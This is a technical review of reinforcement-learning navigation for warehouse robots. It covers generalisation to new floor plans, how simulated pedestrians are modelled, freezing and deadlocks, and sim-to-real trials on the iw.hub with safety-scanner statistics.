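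The SAC policy then went through a six-stage curriculum. The arena grew from 10 m to 50 m a side, the moving obstacles increased from one to five, their speed rose from 0.45 to 1.4 m/s, and the fixed obstacles increased from two to four. The policy advanced only when it succeeded in at least 75% of 100 test episodes and collided in at most 15%, with steady results. It did worst in the first stage, with 81% success and 9% collisions, and reached 96% to 99% success in the later stages. The first stage was the most crowded, with 33 m² of floor per obstacle against about 280 m² in the last, although it was supposed to be the easiest.

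For the main tests, Wilson took the policy from the fifth stage and changed one setting at a time, with 50 episodes per setting. Success stayed between 96% and 100% with up to 12 moving obstacles instead of four, up to ten fixed ones instead of three, and obstacle speeds of up to 3 m/s instead of 1.2. Obstacles that circled instead of moving back and forth cost at most four points. Arena size made a much larger difference:

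| Side of the arena | Floor per obstacle | Success | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 14 m² | 18% | Collisions (82%) |
| 25 m | 89 m² | 70% | Collisions (28%) |
| 50 m (training size) | 357 m² | 98% | |
| 70 m | 700 m² | 86% | Time limit (10%) |
| 100 m | 1,429 m² | 36% | Collisions (58%) |

The tolerance for extra obstacles is only slightly reassuring, because even with 12 moving and three fixed obstacles there is about 170 m² of floor per obstacle, and warehouse aisles are more crowded than that. The 10 m row puts the same seven obstacles into one twenty-fifth of the floor area, so it changes crowding as well as size.

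A separate test is less ambiguous. In a 15 m arena with two fixed and two moving obstacles, the policy succeeded in 52% of episodes and collided in the other 48%. It had already trained at 10 m and 20 m as the arena size increased, and at 20 m, with the same number of obstacles moving slightly more slowly, it had succeeded in 98% of episodes. Because the policy had once handled sizes on either side of 15 m, the most likely explanation is that training in larger halls overwrote what it had learned in small ones. Wilson does not report rerunning the later policy in the early stages, which would confirm or rule this out.

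The thesis offers another explanation, that the robot starts close to the walls and triggers the proximity penalty. That can explain slow learning in the first stage but not the test failures, because the penalty affects the network only during training.

Wilson also tried to repair the policy with 10,000 further training steps in each of three harder settings. With more moving obstacles, the results did not change. With faster obstacles, success fell from 99% to 95%. With extra obstacles and higher speed together, success fell from 97.5% to 86.5% and collisions rose from 2.5% to 13.5%. Wilson attributes the largest loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. These are single runs, but they suggest that briefly retraining robots after moving the racks could make them perform worse.

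### How a floor plan gets into the network

Training adjusts a network only for the inputs it receives during training, and those depend on the floor plan. Aisle width determines the lidar readings to the sides, while aisle length determines the readings ahead and the distance to the goal. In a new layout, the network receives values, or combinations of values, that did not occur in training. It still outputs a speed, and that number doesn't indicate that the situation is unfamiliar.

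Narrower aisles put a robot in conditions it rarely met in training. Wilson's curriculum reward penalised the robot for coming within 0.9 m of anything, a distance it can nearly always keep in a 50 m hall with seven obstacles. The centre line of a 1.6 m aisle is only 0.8 m from the racks, so the robot would have to drive the whole aisle within the penalised distance, where it learned mainly to move away.

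Collisions also increase when sight lines are longer, rising from 2–4% to 58% in the 100 m arena. Wilson attributes this to longer trips, which give the robot more chances to hit something. But the trip is only about twice as long as in training, which would roughly double the collision rate at the same risk per metre, and the increase should be smaller because the obstacles are four times sparser. Distances far beyond the trained range are a likelier cause, because the network takes the distance to the goal as a direct input.

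Designers can keep those inputs in a familiar range. The FlashNav networks of Wang and colleagues use roughly the reciprocal of each obstacle distance, so walls at 20 m and 40 m produce similar inputs (0.05 and 0.025), while obstacles at 0.5 m and 1 m produce very different ones (2 and 1). When a classical planner supplies the route, the network's goal is the first point on the path at least 2 m away, so the network can treat a 100 m trip as a series of short ones. This probably explains part of the large benefit that Jestel and colleagues found from planned paths, which also help in dead ends.

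Denser clutter changes which turns work best. A gap that was always wide enough in training may be too narrow on a busier floor. The iw.hub's training layouts kept groups of objects at least 2.3 m apart, so a shift that leaves pallets 1.5 m apart would create narrower gaps between groups than any in training.

A network can also memorise where things are. The *IndustryNav* policies receive the robot's coordinates, so a network trained in a building can learn to turn at a certain spot regardless of what the camera shows. Wilson's TD3 and SAC policies also received coordinates. When the obstacles were moved, the TD3 policy failed every test but the SAC policy passed them all, so a policy given coordinates doesn't necessarily memorise the layout. For the curriculum, Wilson replaced the coordinates with the direction of the goal.

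A policy can fail at dead ends unlike any in its training. Ali (2026), in *Guidance, Navigation, and Control Techniques for Service Robotics*, tested a policy in a maze-like world with long walls. On one of ten routes, a continuous wall stood directly behind the goal, an arrangement that no training floor had contained. The robot could not determine whether to pass the wall on the left or the right, and it looped and collided four times. With a classical planner, it wandered for 59 m and still did not arrive. The planner had no stored map, only the robot's odometry and lidar readings, so it could not detect what was beyond the wall either.

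### More floors or more varied trips

In a doctoral thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Ali examined what kind of variety in training prepares a robot for new floors. One TD3 policy trained on 16 floors, each 16 m square, with boxes and cylinders in different arrangements. Every episode drew a new start, goal and heading, with the goal 8 to 11 m away and both points at least 1.7 m from any obstacle. The comparison policy, from Xu and colleagues, had trained on 300 obstacle courses, each 4.5 m square, with the same start and goal every time.

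In the maze-like world, both policies followed a route from the mapless planner. A run counted as a success if the robot arrived within 80 seconds, collided no more than three times, and travelled no more than four times the shortest distance. The policy with varied trips completed eight of the ten routes, and the policy with 300 fixed courses completed three. If any collision counts as failure, those totals fall to five and two.

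Ali concludes that varied starts and goals do more for generalisation than additional static scenes. This is plausible, because a network can learn one manoeuvre per course when the trip is fixed, but has to use the goal direction and the scan when the trip is random. However, the floors also differed in size, tightness and number, so Ali acknowledges that the result cannot be credited to the random trips alone. A policy trained in 4.5 m boxes may have failed in a large maze for the same reason that Wilson's failed in a 100 m hall.

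The comparison also uses only one random seed and one attempt per route, and a single attempt is unreliable. In the first experiment, the better policy failed on route 8 after 37.7 m. In a later experiment with the same network, again with a planner, it reached the goal after 16.4 m.

Training on more floors does help when everything else stays the same. Xu and colleagues kept the trips fixed and increased the number of training courses from five to 250. Success on unseen courses rose, and the gap between training and unseen courses shrank. A team can use both kinds of variety by varying the trips on every floor it generates. Nobody has yet tested how to divide a training budget between them, which would mean training on 16 and on 300 floors of the same kind, with both fixed and random trips in each case.

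Transfer is easier when the network does less. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), a network decides which robots get priority, and planning software works out their routes. The researchers trained the network on one warehouse map and tested it on variants with shorter aisles, longer aisles, swapped inbound and outbound docks, or docks interleaved along the walls. Without retraining, the planner had higher throughput with the learned priorities than without them on every variant, and the gains were largest where the new layout made congestion worse. All the variants had the same outer dimensions, and the researchers left other map sizes to future work. The network also played no part in avoiding pallets or people, so these results are weak evidence about how well a policy that steers a robot would transfer.

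Wang and colleagues tested their FlashNav policies on a second, held-out map, and for the physical robots they picked the first saved network that reached 85% on it. That choice is sensible, but because they used the second map to pick the network, a fair estimate for the next building needs a third map.

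## Experiments with moving people and other robots

A new floor plan tests a policy on unfamiliar racks and aisles, but experimenters also choose how the simulated people move. In IndustryNav, the workers walk along preset paths. In most other experiments, a formula controls their movement and often makes them avoid obstacles, including the robot. A policy trained among such people may rely on them to avoid collisions.

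### How simulated people walk

The social force model, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995, treats a walker like a particle. One force draws the walker towards a destination, and others push the walker away from obstacles and people, more strongly the closer they are:

acceleration = (preferred velocity − current velocity) / τ + sum of the pushes

The constant τ sets how quickly a walker returns to the preferred velocity after a disturbance.

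For each pair of agents, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that prevents a collision in the next few seconds, and each agent makes half of that change. If a robot and a worker approaching each other have to shift 0.6 m apart to pass, ORCA assumes each will move 0.3 m. If the worker is reading a pick list and walks straight on, the robot's half is not enough. The robot recalculates at the next step, but again makes up only half of what is missing.

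A learned policy can leave most of the avoiding to people. If simulated people always get out of the way, a robot can drive straight at them and be rewarded for progress without any penalty. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this as the reason for making the robot invisible to the simulated people during training, so that they avoid each other but not the robot. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls the same arrangement "ghost mode".

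### Counting on people to step aside

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured what happens without this precaution. Their simulated robot crossed a 12 m square among 20 people whose movements were controlled by ORCA. They trained three networks with people who avoided the robot and three with people who ignored it, then tested each network on 1,250 episodes in both settings. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision, which counted as a failure.

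| Training | Tested with people who avoid the robot | Tested with people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid the robot | 0.9% | 49.5% |
| People ignore the robot | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A developer who tested the first policy only in its training environment would have seen 99.1% success and no sign of a problem. The policy trained not to rely on people stepping aside was also slightly safer among people who did.

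Some teams train with a robot that is invisible to the people around it, then make it visible for testing because real people react to robots. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) does this. Testing with a visible robot is more realistic, but it barely distinguishes the two policies in the table, which collided in 0.1% and 0.9% of those episodes, whereas a test with people who ignore the robot distinguishes them clearly.

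Yao and colleagues also changed how the people moved at test time. The next table gives success rates for ordinary reinforcement learning and for their method. Their method predicts each person's next position and draws a circle around it, using earlier prediction errors to adjust the circle so that it contains the person about 90% of the time. Constrained training limits how far the robot enters these circles.

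| Test crowd | Ordinary training | With uncertainty circles |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.7% | 96.9% |
| One person in five walks at up to 2 m/s | 74.2% | 87.2% |
| Social-force people instead of ORCA people | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| People in tight groups | 71.1% | 94.1% |

Every learned policy did better among the social-force people, who kept further apart and turned less sharply than the ORCA people, so simulating people with a different formula does not necessarily make the test harder. The policies lost the most performance among hurrying people and groups. The circles recovered much of this loss but slowed the robot, raising its average trip time from 12.9 to 17.5 seconds.

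### Recorded people

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, simulated pedestrians with recorded paths instead of a formula. They extracted the paths from 33.8 hours of first-person walking videos and replayed them in a simulator, where the walkers kept to those paths whatever the robot did. For comparison, they trained two more policies on the same scenes with walkers that reacted to the robot. The social force model controlled the walkers for one policy, and Trajectron++, a network trained to predict walking paths, controlled them for the other.

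They tested all three policies on 2,155 episodes from cities not in the training videos, with each kind of walker. They also ran longer-trained versions in Arena, a separate simulator whose people follow a social-force model. Any collision ended the episode and counted as a failure. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision with a person.

| Trained among | Recorded people | Social-force people | Trajectron++ people | Arena |
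|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 4.4% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% |
| Social-force people | 21.1% | 7.6% | 21.8% | 39.4% |
| Trajectron++ people | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 20.0% |

The policy trained among social-force people did worst in every column, even among social-force people. Its success rate among recorded people was 75.6%, compared with 91.4% for the policy trained on recordings. This is consistent with the policy having learned to rely on people to avoid it. But the Trajectron++ people also reacted to the robot, and the policy trained with them did almost as well as the one trained on recordings until it was tested in Arena. How readily the simulated people give way probably matters more than whether they react at all.

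Wang and colleagues report the uncertainty in these figures from the choice of test episodes, but not the spread between training runs. Their simulator is also imprecise. When they moved the robot along the path of the person who had filmed the video, the simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes, although the person filming had presumably bumped into hardly anyone.

A more lifelike simulated pedestrian does not guarantee a better policy. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) scored models of human behaviour by how closely they resembled recorded humans, then trained policies against them for motorway driving and for handing over objects. The scores did not consistently predict which models produced the best policies. In some cases, training against a different population worked better than training against the one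 used in the test. A warehouse team should therefore judge its simulated workers by how well the trained policy performs, preferably among several kinds of people that it did not encounter in training. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) does this by mixing pedestrians that follow ORCA, a learned policy or a straight line, all with random settings.

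### The freezing robot

A robot that doesn't expect people to cooperate with it can get stuck, which Trautman and Krause described as the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). According to *Frozone* (2020), the robot halts or oscillates when its collision-avoidance software finds that every possible velocity may lead to a collision.

One cause is uncertainty about where a worker will move. If the software allows for a worker drifting sideways at up to 0.5 m/s, after two seconds the worker's body could occupy any part of a band about 2.5 m wide. In a 3 m aisle, that leaves too little room for a robot to pass.

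Better forecasts of each person's path do not solve the freezing problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that a robot knowing everybody's exact path would still freeze if it had no model of cooperation. If two workers walk side by side down an aisle towards the robot, a forecast that they will carry on that way leaves no gap, so the robot stops. In practice they would fall into single file to let it pass, as they would for a colleague with a trolley.

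To keep the robot from freezing, Trautman and Krause forecast the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the forecast includes people making room. Kabir and Mysorewala note that this method may have to trade solution quality against computing time. It also brings back the assumption that people will yield. *Frozone* avoids that assumption by predicting where people are about to close in and steering the robot around those zones early, at densities of up to one person per square metre. Its developers accept that in denser crowds a robot can hardly avoid freezing without human cooperation. Warehouses rarely get that crowded, but two people can fill an aisle and leave the robot no way round.

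Learned policies rarely freeze in simulation. In Yao and colleagues' standard test, a robot steered by the social force model ran out of time in 63% of episodes, while the learned policies almost never did and failed by colliding instead. Among tight groups, the ordinary learned policy never ran out of time but collided in 29% of episodes, so a low timeout rate doesn't mean that a policy has solved the problem. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) found a related fault in general-purpose navigation models. When a pedestrian paused, human operators waited correctly 82% of the time, but the models typically gave up on their target or moved into the person's space.

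Shen and colleagues still list freezing among the challenges of planning around moving obstacles. The remedies for freezing conflict with those for relying too much on people to make room. A robot can invite people to make room, without depending on it, by edging forward at a speed that lets it stop at any moment, but that speed is very low. *RANGER* (2026), whose tests include a simulated warehouse with pedestrians, reports that its training models mutual yielding and the negotiation of shared space only to a limited extent.

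### People the robot cannot see yet

No forecast covers a worker whom a rack still hides. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visibility Limits*, designed a policy called DRL-NSUO for unexpected obstacles of this kind. They argue that rewards for getting closer to the goal lead a robot to hug the inside of a corner, which leaves it little view of whatever is coming round. Their remedy is an extra reward for a lidar scan that changes slowly. At each step the software adds up the readings in part of the scan and compares the total with the previous one:

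v = 10 × (new total / old total − 1) + 1

extra reward = c × (2/v − 1.9) if v is above 1

A mirror-image formula applies below 1. With c at its starting value of 1.5, a steady scan earns 0.15 points per step. If the total grows by 2% in one step, v is 1.2 and the robot loses 0.35 points. It starts losing points when the total changes by about half a percent. Whenever the success rate in training passed 90%, the program raised c by 0.5, so the robot lost more points for sudden changes. The robot can keep the change small by slowing down before the corner or taking it wide.

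As a side effect, this reward also gives 0.15 points per step to a robot standing still in a room where nothing moves, or 30 points over a 200-step episode without discounting. The arrival bonus has to be large enough to make setting off worthwhile.

On 100 cluttered BARN courses, DRL-NSUO succeeded in 94% of runs at 0.5 m/s and 91% at 1.0 m/s, and collided in 3% and 4%. The next-best method, another learned policy that also followed a planned route, succeeded in 88.9% and 86.1%. With 100 courses, these gaps of about five points could be due to chance.

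These figures are for driving through clutter, not around blind corners. For corners, Tan and colleagues show individual runs. In simulation, a second robot crossed at 1.7 m/s on a path timed to meet the first. DRL-NSUO slowed down and kept clear, while a policy with an ordinary distance reward kept its speed and collided. These runs show the intended behaviour but not how reliably it occurs. The reward also only encourages the robot to slow down, whereas the stopping-distance calculation for a blind corner sets a maximum speed.

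### Comfort, distance and predictability

A robot can avoid every collision and still alarm the people around it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Obstacle Avoidance for Robot Movement in Warehouse Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to build people's comfort into the reward. Despite the title, their simulation has no racks or goods. Six simulated people, controlled by ORCA, start on a circle with a 4 m radius and walk to the opposite side while the robot does the same.

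In 500 tests, the learned policy succeeded in 99% of runs and a robot steered by ORCA in 33%. The large gap suggests that the simulated people ignored the robot, which would leave an ORCA robot making only its half of each avoidance manoeuvre. With eight people instead of six, the learned policy's success rate fell to 91%. The study is mainly of historical interest as evidence about warehouses, because it used an open circle without aisles that could be blocked or corners that could hide people.

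In a comfort experiment, Li and colleagues penalized the robot for entering a half-ellipse that extends 1.2 m in front of each person and 0.7 m to the sides. The closest approach grew from 0.14 m to 0.64 m, and the average trip took only 0.14 seconds longer.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar penalty in their street scenes, for coming within 1.2 m of anyone, but collisions with people rose from 4.4% to 11.5% of episodes. The time the robot spent that close to someone also rose, from 0.19 to 0.42 seconds per episode. They do not explain the result. Such a penalty evidently does not always keep a robot farther from people, so a team also has to measure the distance.

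The distances come from theory. Li and colleagues took theirs partly from Edward Hall's 1966 work on personal space, which describes the distances people keep from one another and does not cover robots carrying pallets. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues asked anyone how the robot's driving felt. Kabir and Mysorewala compare more than 100 studies of learned navigation around people and find that evaluation favours technical measures over human ones and that the field has no standard social measures.

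Participants' ratings would matter because comfort depends on more than distance. A worker may accept a robot that passes at half a metre on an obvious course but dislike one that swerves at a distance of one metre. A learned policy also makes it harder for workers to predict the robot's movements, because it has no stored route to project onto the floor for them to see.

Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, offer a partial substitute for experiments with people. They added a force from the robot to the social force model of pedestrian movement and fitted the extended model to recorded pedestrians. They simulated the same people with and without that force and measured how far the robot's presence moved them off their paths. This would show whether a robot completes its trips by making workers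 walk around it, but it cannot show whether the workers mind.

### Several robots in one aisle

Robots can also deadlock, meaning that each robot needs floor that another occupies, so none can move. The simplest case is two robots that meet head-on in an aisle too narrow for passing. If both run the same network without random variation and their situations mirror each other, they receive the same readings and issue the same command. Both wait, or both back out and drive in again. *FASTFUNNELS* (2026) attributes the slowness of many multi-robot systems in narrow spaces to deadlocks that arise when the robots try to preserve safety.

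*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) tests robots in two-way traffic in a corridor 5 m long and 1.5 m wide. A learned policy drives each robot throughout. When a detector recognises a deadlock, a classical planner works out paths for the robots involved and sends them temporary waypoints. A trial succeeds only if every robot arrives, so if each of four robots arrived 95% of the time independently of the others, only 81% of trials would succeed.

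Learning can also help resolve deadlocks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared learned policies with rule-based methods in simulated grids, including warehouse layouts. The learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots shared information during training but each acted on its own observations afterwards. In simpler layouts, or with plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing, so a site with wide aisles has little to gain from learned coordination.

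Many warehouses leave coordination to a central planner. In prioritised planning, the planner chooses a path for one robot at a time and treats the paths already chosen as obstacles. The order can determine whether the planner finds a solution. Suppose one robot needs to leave a dead-end aisle and another needs to enter it and stay. If the planner starts with the entering robot, that robot's path blocks the other's only way out. Starting with the leaving robot avoids this, because the entering robot can wait until the aisle is clear.

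*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* uses reinforcement learning to choose the order in which a classical planner computes the robots' paths. On simulated warehouse maps, this raised throughput by 25% on average compared with a random order. A random order is a weak baseline, but the method also achieved the highest total throughput among the search-based planners in the comparison. The network learned to give priority to robots in congested areas and to send others away from them, which also cleared severe deadlocks quickly. Because the classical planner computes the paths, a poor choice by the network mostly causes delays.

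Central planning depends on robots staying in radio contact, and *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) addresses the loss of that contact. People complicate planning further. The robots in *CARVS* (2026) have no grippers, so workers place the items into their totes by hand. Each stop puts a stationary robot and a person in the path of the robots behind.

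Few experiments test several robots with learned navigation around people. *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had two robots carry objects between two stations in a mock warehouse, then added pedestrians who could block them. The robots neither tracked the people nor predicted their movements. The experiment was a demonstration and did not measure how often such a system fails. Robots that train together could also learn conventions, such as which one backs out of an aisle, that workers and other manufacturers' robots would not follow.

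### Workers who are tired, hurried or carrying loads

A test with simulated people can be enough to reject a policy. A policy that collided in half of all episodes with simulated people who ignore the robot would be unfit for any shared floor. A good result is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe, because real workers differ from simulated ones in ways that affect collisions.

Most of these simulated people are discs with a radius of 0.25 to 0.5 m. A worker carrying a long carton sideways takes up more of the aisle and may not see a low robot over the load. A worker pulling a full pallet truck cannot stop or sidestep as ORCA prescribes, even if they want to yield.

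Hurry is easier to simulate, at least in terms of walking speed. In Yao and colleagues' tests, having one person in five walk fast lowered the ordinary policy's success rate by 18 percentage points. But a hurried worker may also cut corners, squeeze past a moving robot or step out from between two pallets, and raising the speed limit doesn't reproduce these behaviors.

Fatigue delays workers' reactions, and workers may also react wrongly, for example by dodging to the same side as the robot, stopping halfway across its path or turning back for a dropped box. Making the robot invisible to simulated people covers only the extreme case of a worker who never reacts. A policy may cope with people who yield and with people who ignore the robot, yet fail with someone who starts to yield and then changes course.

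Simulated people also have no memory from one episode to the next. Real workers who have seen a robot stop for them many times may begin to walk in front of it without looking. This effect of the policy's own caution would show up in records from working sites but not in a simulator that starts each episode afresh.

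## Trials on physical robots

Trials on physical robots reveal some of what simulated tests leave out. The performance a robot loses outside the simulator is called the sim-to-real gap. In October 2026, Abi Hana and colleagues published a benchmark that measures this gap on the iw.hub, in the same test hall they had recreated in simulation for training.

### Five tasks for an industrial robot

The iw.hub has a front camera, two flat laser scanners and a small onboard computer. The team compared four ways of driving it:

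- The NVIDIA policy learned to drive an iw.hub in NVIDIA's own simulated warehouses and office, and never trained in a copy of the test hall.
- The twin policy trained in the digital twin of the hall.
- The Cosmos policy had the same training, plus a photorealistic copy of every recorded episode.
- The Idealworks stack is the classical software that the iw.hub uses in production. It plans a route on a map and detects obstacles with lidar.

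The learned policies use the camera image, a short straight route, the goal heading and the robot's speed, without a map or lidar. Each controller attempted each task about 30 times. A run succeeded if the robot almost stopped within 0.5 m of the goal. A collision or timeout ended the run as a failure. The time limit was two minutes for most tasks and longer for the obstacle course.

| Task | NVIDIA policy | Twin policy | Cosmos policy | Idealworks stack |
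|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty floor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drive along a narrow aisle | 83.3% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Weave between parked robots and dollies | 6.7% | 54.8% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Cross a floor where other robots cut across | 71.4% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Reach a distant, hidden goal | not run | not run | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 6.7% to 83.3% is from the course of parked obstacles only. Averaged over the first four tasks, the learned policies succeeded in 65.3%, 82.9% and 91.7% of runs. The Idealworks stack reached the goal every time without a collision, but it also had a map and lidar. The benchmark therefore compares sensors as well as methods, and it can't show how a learned policy would do with the same information.

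The robot needed a classical planner to reach the distant goal. In the digital twin, where the policies had no planner, all three drove towards the hidden goal and hit something in every run, after covering 86% to 89% of the distance. For the physical robot, the engineers first gave the policy the planner's curved route. The policy had trained only on straight routes, so the robot left the route and entered restricted zones. They then cut the route into straight legs, which the robot followed successfully in every run. A leg can deviate from the planned route by up to 0.5 m, enough to clip the corner of a restricted zone, which in a warehouse might be a pedestrian walkway. The software also plans only once per goal, even if the robot swerves far off course.

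### Collisions and the safety scanner

The iw.hub has a safety laser scanner that halts it when something comes too close, whatever the policy commands. Abi Hana and colleagues counted these stops as well as the collisions. The table gives averages per run.

| Controller | Collisions, parked obstacles | Safety stops, parked obstacles | Collisions, crossing robots | Safety stops, crossing robots |
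|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA policy | 0.28 | 20.60 | 0.07 | 1.71 |
| Twin policy | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Cosmos policy | 0.24 | 4.41 | 0.08 | 1.29 |
| Idealworks stack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Among parked obstacles, the Cosmos policy reached its goal far more often than the twin policy, but it had collisions and triggered more than twice as many safety stops. The twin policy never hit anything there, so all of its failures were timeouts. Comparing only success rates would lead a manager to choose the Cosmos policy despite its collisions.

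The Cosmos policy's 24% collision figure is inconsistent with its success rate, because a collision ends the run as a failure and the policy failed in only one run out of six. Either some collisions were counted more than once or the two averages cover different runs.

The collision counts reflect the policy and the scanner together. The scanner halted the robot about 130 times in the Cosmos policy's roughly 30 runs among parked obstacles, and nobody can tell how many of those stops prevented a collision. Even with the Idealworks stack, the scanner stopped the robot about once per run when other robots crossed its path.

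For the task with crossing robots, the team measured reaction time from the moment an obstacle entered the robot's path until the robot slowed down or turned. The Cosmos policy took 6.2 seconds, while the others took about 3 seconds each. This is not the *t* in the stopping-distance formula, because an obstacle may enter the path while it is still far away. A halt by the safety scanner would also count as slowing down. Even so, a policy that takes twice as long to respond relies more on the scanner. None of the learned policies had trained with moving obstacles, and their collision rates in this task, two or three collisions each, are too close to rank.

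### What thirty runs can settle

Thirty runs are enough to reject a very poor policy. The NVIDIA policy's 6.7% success rate matches two successes in 30 runs, and a policy with a true rate above about 21% would rarely have so few. Thirty runs can also reveal a large difference between two policies. The rates of 54.8% and 83.3% match 17 successes in 31 runs and 25 in 30, and two equally good policies would differ that much only about 3% of the time. In the trials among crossing robots, the difference between 80.0% and 83.3% is only one run.

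Perfect scores are harder to interpret, because thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 10%. The Idealworks stack succeeded in all of its roughly 150 runs over the five tasks, which lowers that limit to about 2% for tasks like these. Demonstrating a low accident rate takes far more driving. Safety stops are more useful in a small trial, because 130 of them give a much steadier average than a handful of collisions. They can show within a day that a policy keeps driving too close to obstacles.

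More runs of the same kind would still leave some questions unanswered. Researchers laid out each course in a hall that belongs to the robot's maker, then started each run and ended it within minutes. The moving obstacles were other iw.hubs, and no task involved people. Short supervised runs also miss faults that build up over weeks, such as dust on the lens or a camera knocked out of line by a pallet. Each learned policy came from a single training run.

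### The replica and the hall

In the digital twin, the team rebuilt the four tasks that had no moving obstacles, with the same static obstacles, starting points and goals, and ran each learned policy 300 times per task. The table shows success in the twin and then in the hall.

| Task | NVIDIA policy | Twin policy | Cosmos policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 90.3% → 100% | 93.0% → 100% | 92.0% → 100% |
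| Narrow aisle | 87.7% → 83.3% | 99.7% → 96.8% | 98.7% → 100% |
| Parked obstacles | 51.3% → 6.7% | 72.0% → 54.8% | 71.0% → 83.3% |

The twin and Cosmos policies' success rates among parked obstacles differed by one percentage point in the simulated replica but by 28 points in the hall. The NVIDIA policy also ranked last in the replica, but it performed far better there than in the hall. In a separate simulation of the hall with 22 randomly placed objects, it succeeded in 82% of 640 runs. A developer with only that figure would not have expected its 6.7% success rate in the hall.

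Abi Hana and colleagues caution against comparing the simulated and real percentages directly, because they could reproduce object positions and starting headings only roughly and they varied the replica more widely than the hall. They argue that the policies' rankings can still be compared, and they attribute the Cosmos policy's lead to the photorealistic images. That is the most likely explanation, but the images also doubled the training data, and each policy was trained only once, so some of the lead may be due to chance.

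The types of failure also differed between the replica and the hall. In the replica, nearly every failure was a collision, and the twin policy collided in 28% of its runs among parked obstacles. In the hall, it never collided in such runs but got stuck instead. A likely reason is that the safety scanner halts the physical robot before contact, and if the policy keeps commanding the same movement, the robot stays there until time runs out. Without the scanner, some of those timeouts might have been collisions.

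Policies with high success rates can still drive much worse in the hall than in simulation. On the empty floor, all three policies succeeded on every run in the hall but took 27 to 41 seconds, compared with 9 to 10 seconds in the replica. The NVIDIA policy reversed its steering direction about 24 times per run, compared with four in simulation. Inaccuracies in the replica may explain part of the gap, since its robots also finished in about half the time that the Idealworks stack needed in the hall.

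### Where the gap comes from

Cosmos changes only how the training images look, so if it explains the Cosmos policy's lead, appearance accounts for much of the gap on a robot that steers by camera. Designers can avoid this problem by not feeding images to the network. In the NavRL++ system of Xu and colleagues, separate software converts camera or lidar data into distances to fixed obstacles and a short list of moving ones. A simulator can reproduce this data far more easily than it can reproduce camera images. The other causes of the gap affect both designs.

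Random sensor noise is the easiest cause to simulate. When Xu and colleagues tested their simulated faults one at a time, noise, delay and altered motor response each lowered the success rate by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. Noise had the largest effect on how smoothly the robot moved. With all the faults combined, the robot's speed changes were about 2.5 times as large as in the simulator without faults.

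Glass, dark surfaces and shiny wrapping cause lidar errors that repeat from scan to scan, so averaging doesn't remove them. A lidar measures the light that returns to it. Clear glass lets most of the beam through, so the scanner may report the wall behind. Stretch film can reflect the beam away like a mirror, and black plastic absorbs much of it. If the software treats a missing return as the maximum range, a wrapped pallet looks like open floor. Random noise in training does not prepare a policy for this, and neither does the NavRL++ practice of hiding obstacles at random, because it hides only moving ones. The iw.hub trials don't test wrapped goods either, since their parked obstacles were robots and dollies. To reproduce these errors, a simulator could delete whole patches of readings on chosen objects, and a site can park a wrapped pallet in front of the robot.

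Delay adds to the stopping distance. The learned Cosmos policy takes 54 milliseconds to turn an image into a command and issues 5 to 8 commands a second, while the Idealworks stack takes 50 milliseconds and issues 15 to 20. If an obstacle appears just after the camera has taken a frame, the Cosmos policy can take up to a quarter of a second to respond, and the Idealworks stack up to 0.12 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot travels up to 25 cm in that time with the Cosmos policy and up to 12 cm with the Idealworks stack.

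The command rate matters most when obstacles move. Xu and colleagues tested their policy among moving obstacles at different command rates. Its success rate was 88.3% at 50 commands a second, 86.6% at 10, 82.5% at 5 and 72.9% at 2. Their robots were not iw.hubs, but the results suggest that a slow computer starts to reduce safety at around 5 to 8 commands a second.

A heavy load changes how a robot responds to commands. If the brakes can supply only a fixed force, doubling the total mass halves the deceleration and doubles the braking distance. Engineers size brakes and set speed limits for the heaviest load, but a policy trained on an empty robot may still start braking too late. The closest NavRL++ comes to varying the load is randomly varying the speed controller by up to 40%, so that the robot takes between 0.32 and 1.12 seconds to reach a new speed. A loaded robot can weigh several times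 as much as an empty one, so a warehouse team would probably need a wider range.

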